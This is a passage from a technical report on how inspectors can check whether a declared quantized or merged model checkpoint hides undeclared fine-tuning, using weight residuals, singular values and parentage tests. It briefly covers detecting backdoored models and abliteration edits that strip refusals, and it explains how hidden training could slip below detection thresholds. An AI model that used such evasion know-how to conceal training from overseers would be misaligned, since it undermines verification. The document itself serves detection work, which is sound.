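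Saving the file in bfloat16 adds a relative rounding error of about 0.16% over a whole matrix. The residual is therefore 0.16% if the model was only merged, and √(0.5² + 0.16²) = 0.52% if hidden training changed the weights by 0.5%. The closer parent differs from the observed model by 0.8% in each of the two merge directions, plus any hidden training and rounding.

| | Honest merge | Merge with hidden training |
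|---|---|---|
| Difference from the closer parent | 1.14% | 1.25% |
| Residual after the fit | 0.16% | 0.52% |
| Shrink, using squared lengths | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Shrink, using plain lengths | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The secretly trained model scores far above the 0.30 threshold with either way of calculating the shrink. The hidden change would have to reach about 1.7% with squared lengths, or 1.1% with plain lengths, for the score to fall below the threshold. Both figures are more than half the size of the change that made each parent.

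The size of the residual is a much better test. In this example, hidden training makes the residual more than three times as large as rounding alone would. The inspector can also check individual weights, as in the cell test for quantization. If the developer only merged the models and rounded the result, each observed weight should be the bfloat16 value nearest to the calculated mixture. Hidden training of 0.5% would move more than half of the weights to a different value.

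This only works if the fit follows the recipe closely. For NeuralPipe, modelDNA's overall mixture had a cosine of 0.99996 with the real model, or a residual of about 0.9%. That is larger than the change from hidden training in the example, although most of it probably comes from using one pair of proportions for all layers when the real proportions differed between layers. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a method that chooses a separate proportion for every matrix, so an inspector should fit each matrix separately. For a 7-billion-weight model, the fit then has a few hundred coefficients, far too few to reproduce changes spread over billions of weights.

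Even so, any hidden training that moves the weights along a task vector will change the fitted proportions without adding to the residual. In the example, moving the weights a further 0.1% towards the first parent would raise its fitted proportion from 0.60 to 0.65 and leave no residual. If the developer declared the proportions, the inspector should use those and treat any departure from them as unexplained.

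### Random drops, missing parents and similar parents

DARE makes the residual much harder to interpret. At a density of 0.6, the random drops add an error to each task vector equal to √(0.4/0.6), or 82%, of the vector's length. In the worked example, this error alone would leave a residual of about 1.2%, and hidden training of 0.5% would raise it only to 1.3%. Monarch has the same problem. Its shrink was 0.219, below the threshold, so the tool labeled a real merge ambiguous.

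Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the pattern of the errors. DARE's errors follow the parents' changes from weight to weight, whereas those from later fine-tuning should not. An inspector with the full weights could also check each value, because DARE can produce only a few at each position. Suppose a base weight is 0.50, the parents' changes to it are 0.03 and −0.02, the merging proportions are 0.6 and 0.4, and the density is 0.6. If they survive, the changes contribute 0.03 and −0.0133, so the merged weight can only be 0.50, 0.53, 0.4867 or 0.5167. An observed value of 0.51 would contradict the declaration. With three parents there are at most eight possible values. Nobody appears to have tried this test, and it would be of little use for weights where the parents' changes are smaller than the gaps between bfloat16 values.

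Leaving a parent off the list can make a merge look like hidden training. If the inspector in the worked example didn't know about the second parent, the fit would still give 0.6 for the first, but the residual would be 0.82%, more than the 0.52% caused by hidden training. The fitted proportions can also mislead. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out AlphaMonarch's real parent and used its more distant ancestors instead, the fit gave one of them a share of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than the proportions of the merge. Before treating a large residual as evidence of training, the inspector should ask the developer whether the list of parents is complete.

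Parents with similar task vectors cause less trouble. If two task vectors have a correlation of 0.987, as in Monarch, their separate proportions are about six times as uncertain as for unrelated ones. modelDNA warns when the correlation exceeds 0.95. But shifting some of the share from one such parent to the other barely changes the mixture, so the residual stays about the same, and an inspector looking for hidden training doesn't need to know the exact split.

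An even simpler check works for some parents. If a weight has its base value in every parent, none of the methods described above should change it, apart from occasional rounding. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had moved 77% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and 71% of those in RLinf-math-1.5B by less than 0.00001 from their shared base model, which they counted as no change. At least 48% of the weights must therefore be practically unchanged in both models, and should also be practically unchanged in a merge of the two. If many of those weights have moved, merging can't be the explanation.

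### Re-running the merge

Repeating the merge avoids most of these difficulties, just as repeating the quantization does. Arcee's *mergekit* reads its instructions from a configuration file that lists the method, the models, the base, the proportions and the number format. Goddard and colleagues designed these files to make merges easy to repeat and share. According to its manual, *mergekit* can run merges entirely on a CPU, so the inspector doesn't need a GPU.

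For example, the recipe published in Hugging Face's *Monarch 7B* lists the base model, the three parents with their proportions and densities, the bfloat16 format, and the random seed of 0, which determines what DARE drops. The density is 0.65 for the first parent and 0.6 for the others. Bin Adil and Aamir mention only 0.6, so an inspector who relied on their description would produce different weights. The recipe doesn't include the version of mergekit or hashes of the parents' files. If a publisher later replaced one of those files under the same name, a re-run wouldn't reproduce the model, even if the developer was honest.

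Other recipes leave out the seed. Hugging Face's *FlashbackMist dare*, for example, gives all the proportions and densities for a dare_ties merge but no seed, so nobody can repeat its random drops from the recipe alone. Even with the same seed, the random numbers may differ between a CPU and a GPU, or between software versions, so a declaration for a DARE merge should name the hardware and software versions as well as the seed. It would be safer still for the developer to save the list of dropped changes.

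Linear averaging, task arithmetic, slerp and TIES should be easier to re-run because they use no random numbers. Most of their arithmetic also treats each weight separately, which avoids the chain of adjustments that makes GPTQ so sensitive to the type of GPU. Slerp needs long sums to find the angle between two models, but a tiny error in the angle would rarely change a weight after rounding to bfloat16. A repeated merge should therefore match the original closely, but there seems to be no published bit-for-bit test of this. Such a test would be easy to do because another user has already uploaded a model made with the NeuralPipe recipe, Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B-slerp*, which could be compared with the original.

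The proportions need to be exact for a bit-for-bit match. In the worked example, rounding a proportion from 0.3627 to 0.36 moves the weights by less than 0.01%. This hardly affects the residual, but it would change some of the rounded weights. mergekit can also combine models with different vocabularies by filling in missing rows of the embedding tables, sometimes with averages. The inspector needs the settings used for this step to reproduce the tables.

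With mergekit, the result of one merge can be an input to the next, so the declaration has to cover every stage. mergekit can also build a larger model by copying whole layers from different parents, a method called passthrough. modelDNA rejects these models because their layers don't line up with any one parent's. But an inspector with all the files should be able to check them easily, since each layer should be an exact copy of a layer in one of the parents.

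### Merging methods that involve training

Developers sometimes use training to choose the proportions in which they merge models. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) describes two methods, AdaMerging and Expert Merging, that learn these proportions by gradient descent from unlabeled data (examples without the correct answers). A strict reader of the draft treaty could call this training. The inspector can still treat the result as an ordinary merge, because it is a weighted sum of the parents and can be reproduced from the final proportions without repeating the gradient descent.

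*HyperFix* (Kim and Wang, 2026) is harder to classify because it uses a separate trained network to predict corrections to the merged weights. These corrections are not linear in the task vectors, so even if the developer honestly reports a HyperFix merge, it would leave a residual that looks unexplained. The inspector would need the correction network to reproduce that residual, and would also have to ask how the developer trained the network.

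Methods such as FuseLLM train one model to match the combined predictions of several. *AttnDiff* calls this "distribution merging", but Goddard and colleagues point out that it requires additional training. *AttnDiff* compared the weights of FuseLLM-7B with those of its three sources and found a cosine of 0.9997 with Llama 2 7B, but only 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0.00 with MPT. Its weights therefore look like those of a fine-tune of Llama 2.

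An inspector also can't rely on a model's test scores to tell merging from training. Goddard and colleagues used slerp to merge Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron, a medical model. Without further training, the merged model beat both parents on all six benchmarks they tried. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) found that merges of Qwen2.5 models mostly scored between their parents. A merged model that outperforms both parents may therefore be unusual, but its scores don't show that somebody trained it.

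### Every parent needs its own history

As with quantization, a matching re-run doesn't rule out earlier training of the inputs. Suppose June is an even average of March and another model, X. If the developer trained X in May, the re-run will still match perfectly, and June will contain half of the change from that training. The inspector needs a copy or hash from before the restriction for every parent, not only for March. If a parent is a merge or a fine-tune, the inspector also needs to check its inputs, back to files from before the restriction.

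The tests for finding a model's parent don't handle merges well. Ogawa and colleagues search for the best family tree, in which every model has exactly one parent, so their method can't represent a merge. Li and colleagues say they haven't validated their direction test on complex family histories. An inspector can still test each parent separately with these methods, but has to get the overall structure from the developer.

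Better records would help. *Model Merging* (2026) mentions Git-Theta, which tracks changes and merges of model weights the way programmers track changes to source code. A developer who used it would have a history of every parent model but would also control that history, so an inspector would want an outside party to store a hash of each entry when it is made.

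## Recognising fine-tuning in the residual

When the declared operation doesn't reproduce the observed checkpoint, the inspector has to explain what is left over. For a merge, this residual is what remains after subtracting the fitted mixture. If nobody can re-run a quantization exactly, the residual contains rounding errors along with any trained change. In both cases, the inspector looks for patterns that training leaves in the weights.

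A common summary is that fine-tuning makes low-rank or sparse changes. This is too simple, because the pattern depends on the training method.

| Training method | Stored weights left unchanged | Rank of the change in a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | All of them in matrices without LoRA, otherwise it depends on the size of the change | At most the LoRA rank, apart from rounding |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 0.6% to 18.8% | High, with a few strong directions |
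| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 36% to 92% | Nearly full |

The percentages come from *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 15 models with their parents. Only three of the 15 had supervised fine-tuning, so the range for that method rests on little evidence.

### LoRA

Because LoRA limits the rank of the change, its update is easiest to see in the singular values of the weight difference. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 1, so its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is 4,096. Suppose a rank-16 LoRA update changes it by 2%. The update then has length 82, and if its 16 directions are equally strong, each singular value is 82/√16, or about 20. Saving the result in bfloat16 adds rounding errors whose singular values are at most about 0.2. Sorted from largest to smallest, the singular values of the weight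 difference therefore drop a hundredfold after the sixteenth. The drop suggests a low-rank update, and its position gives the rank.

LoRA can also leave a trace in the fine-tuned matrix itself. Each singular value belongs to a pair of singular vectors, which are the directions of the column and the row in that simple matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the parent's directions. They called a direction an "intruder dimension" if its cosine with every parent direction was below a threshold. In versions of Llama 2 7B trained on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics.

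An intruder is a good sign of LoRA, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because an intruder has to be strong enough to rank among the parent's top directions. Even a matrix of random weights with standard deviation 1 has a largest singular value of about 128, and trained matrices usually have larger ones. The update in the example, with singular values near 20, would probably not produce an intruder near the top. An inspector who has the parent would therefore do better to look at the weight difference, where the parent's directions have cancelled. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning barely turns a matrix's strongest directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning turns them much more, so searching for intruders is unlikely to reveal reinforcement learning.

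LoRA-style training doesn't always leave a low rank either. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe several methods that raise it:

- ReLoRA adds its update to the weights every so often and starts again with a new one. Ten rounds at rank 16 can give a change of rank 160.
- LoHa multiplies two low-rank matrices entry by entry, which can turn rank 16 into rank 256.
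- HiRA multiplies a low-rank matrix entry by entry with the parent's weights, and the result can have almost any rank.

HiRA should still be recognisable, because dividing each weight's change by the parent's weight should again give a low-rank matrix. Rounding makes this ratio unreliable for very small weights, however.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning of all weights usually leaves a change of nearly full rank, but rank alone describes this change poorly because random noise has nearly the same rank. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. In the average matrix, 97% of the singular values of the change were at least 1% as large as the largest one. The figure was 99.6% for pure noise, taken as the difference between two random starting points of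 the same model.

The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, gives a different result. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of 12/9, or 1.33. In Altaf's experiment, the stable rank of the trained change was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The change had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of public models with up to 8 billion weights.

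Inspectors need to confirm the parent model before they rely on this shape, because the difference between unrelated models can have it too. Altaf compared a public fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its supposed base model. Their weights had a cosine of 0.00, so the models didn't share a starting point. Yet the stable rank of their difference was 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real fine-tuning change. Altaf found the right base in another branch of the repository.

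### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were practically unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and in the four models whose ranks the paper lists, the change had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

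A change can be sparse and still have full rank. If training changes only the four diagonal entries of a 4 by 4 matrix, 75% of the weights stay the same but the change has rank 4. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing 4,096 weights (0.02% of the total) can be enough to give the change full rank.

The near-full rank may result more from number formats than from learning. Altaf found that rounding could account for much of the apparent rank in the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also cite a report that rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning, so a good result doesn't require a high-rank change.

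The share of unchanged weights doesn't identify the training method either, so an inspector who finds most weights unchanged can't conclude that the developer used reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. They also found that DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left 81% unchanged when the model had already trained on similar text, but only about 7% when it hadn't. Wu and colleagues list a supervised mathematics model, MiniMath, with 60% of its weights unchanged.

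### How bfloat16 hides small updates

Many weights look unchanged because of the bfloat16 rounding described earlier. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, while most single steps of reinforcement learning move a weight by 0.0000001 to 0.000001. Even at 0.000001 per step, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

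The training software determines whether those steps add up. Many systems keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate, and round only the copy they save. If the software applies each step directly to bfloat16 weights, rounding removes each small step before the next one is added, and the weight may never move. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that direct updates need higher learning rates to compensate. In a first round of experiments, Altaf mistakenly updated bfloat16 weights directly, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

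Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning changes so few weights:

- Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that the model trains on text close to what it already writes, so most weights need little adjustment.
- *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to low learning rates. In its experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, and below that most single steps are too small for bfloat16 to record.
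- Zhu, Zhang and colleagues made most of the sparsity disappear by raising the learning rate, which supports the rounding explanation. But they argue that rounding only makes a deeper pattern visible, because the training software they used keeps its running totals in 32 bits. In their view, the parent model's structure steers training towards some weights and away from others.

Whichever of the three explanations is right, an inspector may find very few unchanged weights, even after reinforcement learning, if the developer trained at a higher learning rate or published 32-bit weights.

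The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes to small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although the two values are about 134 bfloat16 steps apart. For one Mistral model trained by reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues report 81% unchanged with their usual tolerance but 52% with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, Wu and colleagues found 77% unchanged using the looser tolerance, while Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found 54% with a test equivalent to comparing bits. Comparing bits is better for inspectors, since their files contain the exact stored values.

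Longer training tends to change more weights. In 2026 Wu and colleagues followed two models through reinforcement learning and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell, while accuracy went up and down. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen a similar fall in one run, but the share levelled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. The share of unchanged weights therefore doesn't show how long a model was trained.

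Unchanged weights can still help test a declaration. If 80% of the June checkpoint's weights match the March checkpoint's bit for bit and the rest have moved slightly, 4-bit quantization can't explain the difference, because it would have changed nearly all the weights. A merge could explain it if one of the merged models had been trained with reinforcement learning. But a developer can erase this pattern by quantizing the model to 4 bits after training it.

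The positions of the changed weights may provide more evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same parent. In one query matrix, 58% of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. An inspector could check whether an unexplained change falls on the same positions as public training runs from that parent. However, bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so any slight disturbance would change small weights more easily than large ones. As a control, the inspector should also add random noise of the same size to the parent, round it to bfloat16, and see how well the positions that change match those from the public runs.

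### Finding a small change under rounding noise

In a quantized file, the rounding errors may be several times larger than the change made by training. The singular values of the residual can still reveal that change, because rounding errors are spread over thousands of directions, while training often concentrates its effect in a few.

In the earlier example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a rank-16 change of 2%. Rounding to 4 bits adds an error of typically 0.078 to each weight, as calculated earlier for a bell curve. The errors have a total length of 0.078 × 4,096, or about 320. The trained change is only a quarter as long, so it barely increases the total length.

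Random-matrix theory says how strong the strongest direction of pure noise can be. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent errors with typical size e, its largest singular value is close to

e(√m + √n).

Here the formula gives 0.078 × 128, or about 10. The trained change has singular values of about 20, so all 16 should stand out clearly. The formula works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, and in a matrix this large the true value typically differs from it by well under 1%. Altaf uses an equivalent formula for the stable rank, mn/(√m + √n)², and checked it against the differences between randomly initialised models. The formula was accurate to within 0.01 of the maximum rank for every matrix shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

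The noise also pushes the trained singular values up a little. If the change has a singular value a in an n by n matrix, and a is larger than e√n, the combined matrix has one near

a + ne²/a.

If a is smaller than e√n, which is about 5 here, the direction can't be distinguished from the noise. The table applies this to changes that all have a relative size of 2%.

| How the 2% change is spread | Largest singular value of the change | With 4-bit rounding noise | Visible above 10? |
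|---|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 82 | 82 | Yes |
| 16 equal directions | 20 | 22 | Yes |
| 64 equal directions | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| 256 equal directions | 5.1 | 10.0 | No |
| All directions, like noise | 2.6 | 10.3 | Only as slightly stronger noise |

With 4-bit rounding, a rank-16 change is visible if its relative size is at least about 0.5%. With 8-bit rounding, the errors are about 17 times smaller, and the limit falls to about 0.03%. Twenty rounds of ReLoRA at rank 16 could spread a 2% change evenly enough to hide it at 4 bits.

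Full fine-tuning is harder to predict. In this example, its strongest direction stands out only if it holds at least 0.37% of the change's squared length. That share averaged 4.2% in Altaf's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which would give a singular value of about 17. But that model's matrices are much smaller, and the share may be lower in larger ones, where the change can spread over more directions. Nobody appears to have tested this method on large models that were fine-tuned and then quantized.

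Real rounding errors also depart from the theory because their size varies across the matrix. Blocks with larger weights have larger steps, and so larger errors. If the errors in a single row are three times the usual size, that row alone produces a singular value of about 16 without any training. The inspector can allow for this by simulating the noise. They draw random errors for each block, up to half its step in either direction, and use the largest singular value of the simulated matrix in place of the theoretical limit. Quantizing the parent with the stored scales is better still, since it gives the errors that an honest developer would have made.

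Rounding can also shrink a whole matrix slightly, which leaves a scaled-down copy of the parent in the weight difference. If the parent's largest singular value is 600, shrinking the matrix by 1% puts a singular value of 6 into the difference, just enough to be visible. To remove this effect, the inspector subtracts the multiple of the parent that fits the difference best.

GPTQ is the most difficult case because its errors within a row depend on each other and on the sample text. The inspector can run GPTQ on the parent and use the resulting errors for comparison. If the run uses a different type of GPU, many individual codes will differ, but the overall strength of the directions may be about the same. The spectrum could therefore be useful where counting changed codes fails, but this needs testing on honest files.

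### What the strongest directions reveal

The strongest directions of a trained change can show what the model learned. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix. They ran the fine-tuned model on text and measured how closely its activations lined up with each direction. The method flagged any text that fell outside the range set by ordinary conversations.

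The method was tested on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training. It flagged 93% to 100% of the texts that contained the phrase and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. It was less consistent on three models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, flagging 36% to 95% of the relevant questions.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. The directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they confirmed the findings for that model by searching the data for relevant examples.

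An inspector could do the same with the June checkpoint by running it on a large, varied collection of text and reading the passages that align best with each strong direction. If one direction responds to chemistry questions and another to code, rounding is a very unlikely explanation. In the worked example, the directions recovered after 4-bit rounding should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the originals, provided their singular values differ enough to tell them apart.

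The directions don't always reveal what a developer wanted to teach. Altaf trained one model twice, once with real preference labels and once with half of the labels swapped at random, which left nothing useful to learn. Both runs changed the weights in the same directions. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated change. A strong direction may therefore reflect the kind of text used rather than a new ability.

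An inspector who has examples of known training can compare an unknown update with them directly. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes TRACE, which scores an update by its similarity to reference fine-tunes. Some of the references taught the model to comply with harmful requests and others didn't. The full version uses 16 training runs for each objective. TRACE assumes that the unknown checkpoint had supervised fine-tuning, so its score can't show whether any training took place.

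Finding hidden behaviour from weights alone may also be harder in large models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research program that spent several years looking for backdoors. Statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models when there was a set of reference models for comparison, and was much less effective on large ones. An inspector who can subtract a declared parent has an advantage, because most of those methods worked without one.

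### Other edits that look like training

Some edits that involve no training leave patterns like those of fine-tuning. **Pruning** sets chosen weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster. The change can be sparse and have nearly full rank, like the change from reinforcement learning. But simple pruning is easy to recognise, because every observed weight is either zero or identical to the parent's. Some pruning tools also adjust the remaining weights, and an inspector would have to re-run those tools.

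**Direct edits** can look like LoRA of very low rank. The best-known example is abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests by deleting one direction from the outputs of many matrices. The change in each matrix has rank 1. Finding the direction requires running the model on sample prompts but not gradient descent.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured the share of a weight difference's squared length that lies along its strongest direction. He compared 57 abliterated models with 37 ordinary fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. The measure ranked an abliterated model above an ordinary one 90% of the time. When he set the threshold on other model families, it flagged 72% of the abliterated models and 11% of the ordinary ones. The measure was also high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, and it doesn't distinguish edits that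 removed refusals from edits that strengthened them. A high score therefore shows that the change is concentrated in one direction, but not how the developer made it.

The inspector can test for a simple direct edit more precisely. Deleting an output direction from a matrix gives a result that depends only on the parent and that direction. The inspector takes the direction from the weight difference, deletes it from the parent's matrix and compares the result with the observed matrix. If the two match up to rounding for every changed matrix, the edit explains the change without any training. A trained LoRA would be very unlikely to pass this test, because its rows don't have to be determined by the parent's weights. Newer versions of abliteration remove several directions or treat each layer differently, so the inspector may have to test more than one direction.

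An **extracted LoRA** is the hardest to distinguish from hidden training. The developer takes another fine-tuned model, subtracts its base, keeps the 16 strongest directions of the difference and adds them to March. This is only arithmetic, but the resulting change has the same low rank as a LoRA trained on March and may bring the same abilities. Its strongest directions will also respond to particular subjects, because they come from training another model. The inspector has to ask for that model and its base, repeat the extraction and check that it reproduces the change.

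### Which patterns are evidence of training

A residual can show that the declaration is incomplete without showing that anyone trained the model. How strongly a pattern in the residual suggests training depends on what else could have produced it.

| Pattern in the residual | What else could produce it | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Strong directions that respond to particular subjects | An extracted LoRA or an undeclared parent in a merge | Good evidence of training, but possibly of another model |
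| The same low rank in many matrices | An extracted LoRA or a direct edit | Probably LoRA training if nobody can reproduce either edit |
| Small scattered changes, with most other weights identical | A merge with a model trained by reinforcement learning, or pruning that adjusts weights | Not just quantization, and probably training if re-running the other operations fails |
| Strong directions with no clear subject | Uneven rounding errors, GPTQ or the wrong parent | An unexplained change |
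| Nearly full rank with no strong directions | A different quantizer, build or type of GPU | An unexplained change |
| A rank-1 change that follows from the parent | None likely | A direct edit |

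## How often the verdict would be wrong

The patterns in the residual are only evidence, and the inspector still has to report a verdict that the developer can dispute and other inspectors can check. Five verdicts seem defensible.

| Verdict | What the inspector has found |
|---|---|
| Reproduced exactly | Re-running the declared operation on a verified parent gives the same weights |
| Consistent within tolerance | The re-run differs no more than honest re-runs do, and the residual shows no sign of training |
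| Unexplained change | The mismatch exceeds the tolerance, but the residual doesn't point to training |
| Change typical of training | The residual has a pattern that training leaves, and no declared operation or untrained edit reproduces it |
| Not decidable | Nobody can verify the parent, an input is missing, or nobody knows how far honest re-runs differ |

A fixed order of tests keeps the inspector from choosing whichever test gives the answer they expected:

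1. Compare the declared parent with a copy or hash recorded before the restriction began. Without one, the inspector can't clear the developer, whatever the later tests show.
2. Line up the weights and re-run the declared operation. If every restored weight matches, the inspector can stop here.
3. If some weights differ, ask the developer for missing settings and re-run the operation with them.
4. Compare any remaining mismatch with the differences between honest re-runs for the same format, model size and hardware.
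5. Look for training patterns in the residual, even if the mismatch is within the tolerance, and try to reproduce them with edits that involve no training.

A verdict of "unexplained change" leaves open whether the developer trained the model. Bin Adil and Aamir included a similar intermediate category in modelDNA. The tool reports a parent only if it calculates a probability of at least 0.90, and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved.

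### One checkpoint from declaration to verdict

Suppose the developer says June is a 4-bit GGUF copy of March, a model with seven billion weights in 291 tensors. In fact, the developer first trained a rank-16 LoRA on the 128 attention matrices, which changed them by 2%. The results below are invented, but they follow the formulas used earlier for rounding and singular values.

| Test | Invented result | What follows |
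|---|---|---|
| Check March's hash | Matches the hash recorded in March | The parent is genuine |
| Re-run with a standard build | 65 normalization tensors match, all 226 quantized matrices differ | Ask for the build settings |
| Re-run with the developer's build | 163 tensors match, the 128 attention matrices still differ | The build doesn't explain the mismatch |
| Compare with the tolerance | 6% of attention weights differ, against at most 0.2% in honest copies | At least an unexplained change |
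| Find the residual's singular values | 16 of about 21 in each attention matrix, the others below about 8 | Probably a LoRA update |
| Run varied text through the model | The strongest directions respond to programming questions | Rounding is a very unlikely cause |
| Try other explanations | No direct edit fits, and the developer names no other source model | Change typical of training |

The second re-run is the most informative step because a wrong build or importance matrix would probably have changed some feed-forward matrices too, and these now match exactly. The inspector also has to look at each matrix separately, because averaging over the whole file would shrink the 6% to about 2%.

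If the same amount of training had been spread evenly over a thousand directions, no singular value would have stood out, and the verdict would have been "unexplained change".

Real fine-tunes can also change the weights much less than this one does. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a paper on merging versions of an encoder model, reports a fine-tune that moved the weights by 6.34, or about 0.44% of their total length of 1,427.2. Spread evenly over a model's matrices, a change of that size would alter about 1.3% of 4-bit codes, which is still more than six times the tolerance in the example.

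### What the parentage benchmark supports

Bin Adil and Aamir measured how well modelDNA identifies a model's parent. They compared each of 15 public models from six families with eight candidate parents. The organizations that published the models had documented their parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir left a model with extra layers and a GPTQ copy out of the scoring because they expected the tool to give no answer for either.

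The remaining 13 models all scored at least 0.94 against their true parents, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. Bin Adil and Aamir also scored 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families. The highest score was 0.66, so there were no false positives.

A perfect result on a small sample is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in 107 independent pairs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷. This chance falls to 5% when

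p = 1 − 0.05^(1/107) ≈ 2.8%.

The benchmark therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-positive rate is below about 2.8%. For the 13 related models, solving h¹³ = 0.05 gives a minimum hit rate h of 79%, so the tool could still miss about one parent in five. To support a false-positive rate below 1%, the tool would need to classify 299 unrelated pairs without an error.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the 107 pairs aren't independent. They reuse the same few models, so one unusual model could cause several errors at once. Bin Adil and Aamir also left out wrong parents from the right family, since those are related to the model. An inspector would face such cases if a developer named a sibling as the parent.

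The benchmark tests whether the tool can tell that one model derives from another, not whether it can detect hidden training. Its 13 related models are fine-tunes, models with further pre-training and a descendant of a merge. None is a plain quantized copy, so the results can't show how often the tool would wrongly report hidden training when a developer had only quantized a model. They also can't show how often it would detect real hidden training, because the benchmark gave the tool full credit for Nous-Hermes even though it labelled that fine-tune a quantized copy.

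### Why good parentage tests miss training

Like the score by Thakur and Khoury, other parentage tests barely respond to fine-tuning, because researchers design them to survive it. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a test that finds the rotation that best aligns two models' embedding tables. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as the embedding weights, the test still gave 99.8% of its maximum score, although the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing.

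Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found the same problem with four other scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. All four scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.000 for every amount of data.

Chen and colleagues then tried a measure that does respond to training. It compares the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix in the two models, and the score is 1 if both sets span the same space. To make the measure sensitive, they average only the three worst-aligned directions in each matrix, and then the three lowest-scoring layers for each type of matrix. The score fell from 0.976 with 10% of the data to 0.889 with all of it. It was 0.814 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version and only 0.208 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

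This measure could help an inspector estimate how much a model has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Chen and colleagues report that it also reflects how severely quantization, pruning or merging altered a model. The score barely changed in one experiment with DPO, so a score near 1 doesn't rule out training.

Sahai and colleagues came closest to testing known fine-tunes in compressed form. They searched 644 repositories and found nine public fine-tunes of ternary models that they could analyse. Six had exactly the same codes as the original release, so an inspector who compared only codes would have found no change. Yet in one of those six, nearly all the stored matrix values differed from the original's.

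These nine cases don't give a miss rate. The uploaders' training procedures may be unknown, and Sahai and colleagues warn that their count doesn't estimate how common such cases are. The cases also had no matching group of honest copies, and nobody had denied training the models. No published test seems to have mixed honest quantized or merged checkpoints with secretly trained ones and asked inspectors to tell them apart.

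### False alarms when most developers are honest

Even a test with low error rates can produce many false accusations if few developers cheat. Suppose inspectors receive 1,000 declarations and 10 of them are false. Their test catches 95% of hidden training and wrongly flags 1% of honest checkpoints. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false declarations | 9.5 | 0.5 |
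| 990 honest declarations | 9.9 | 980.1 |

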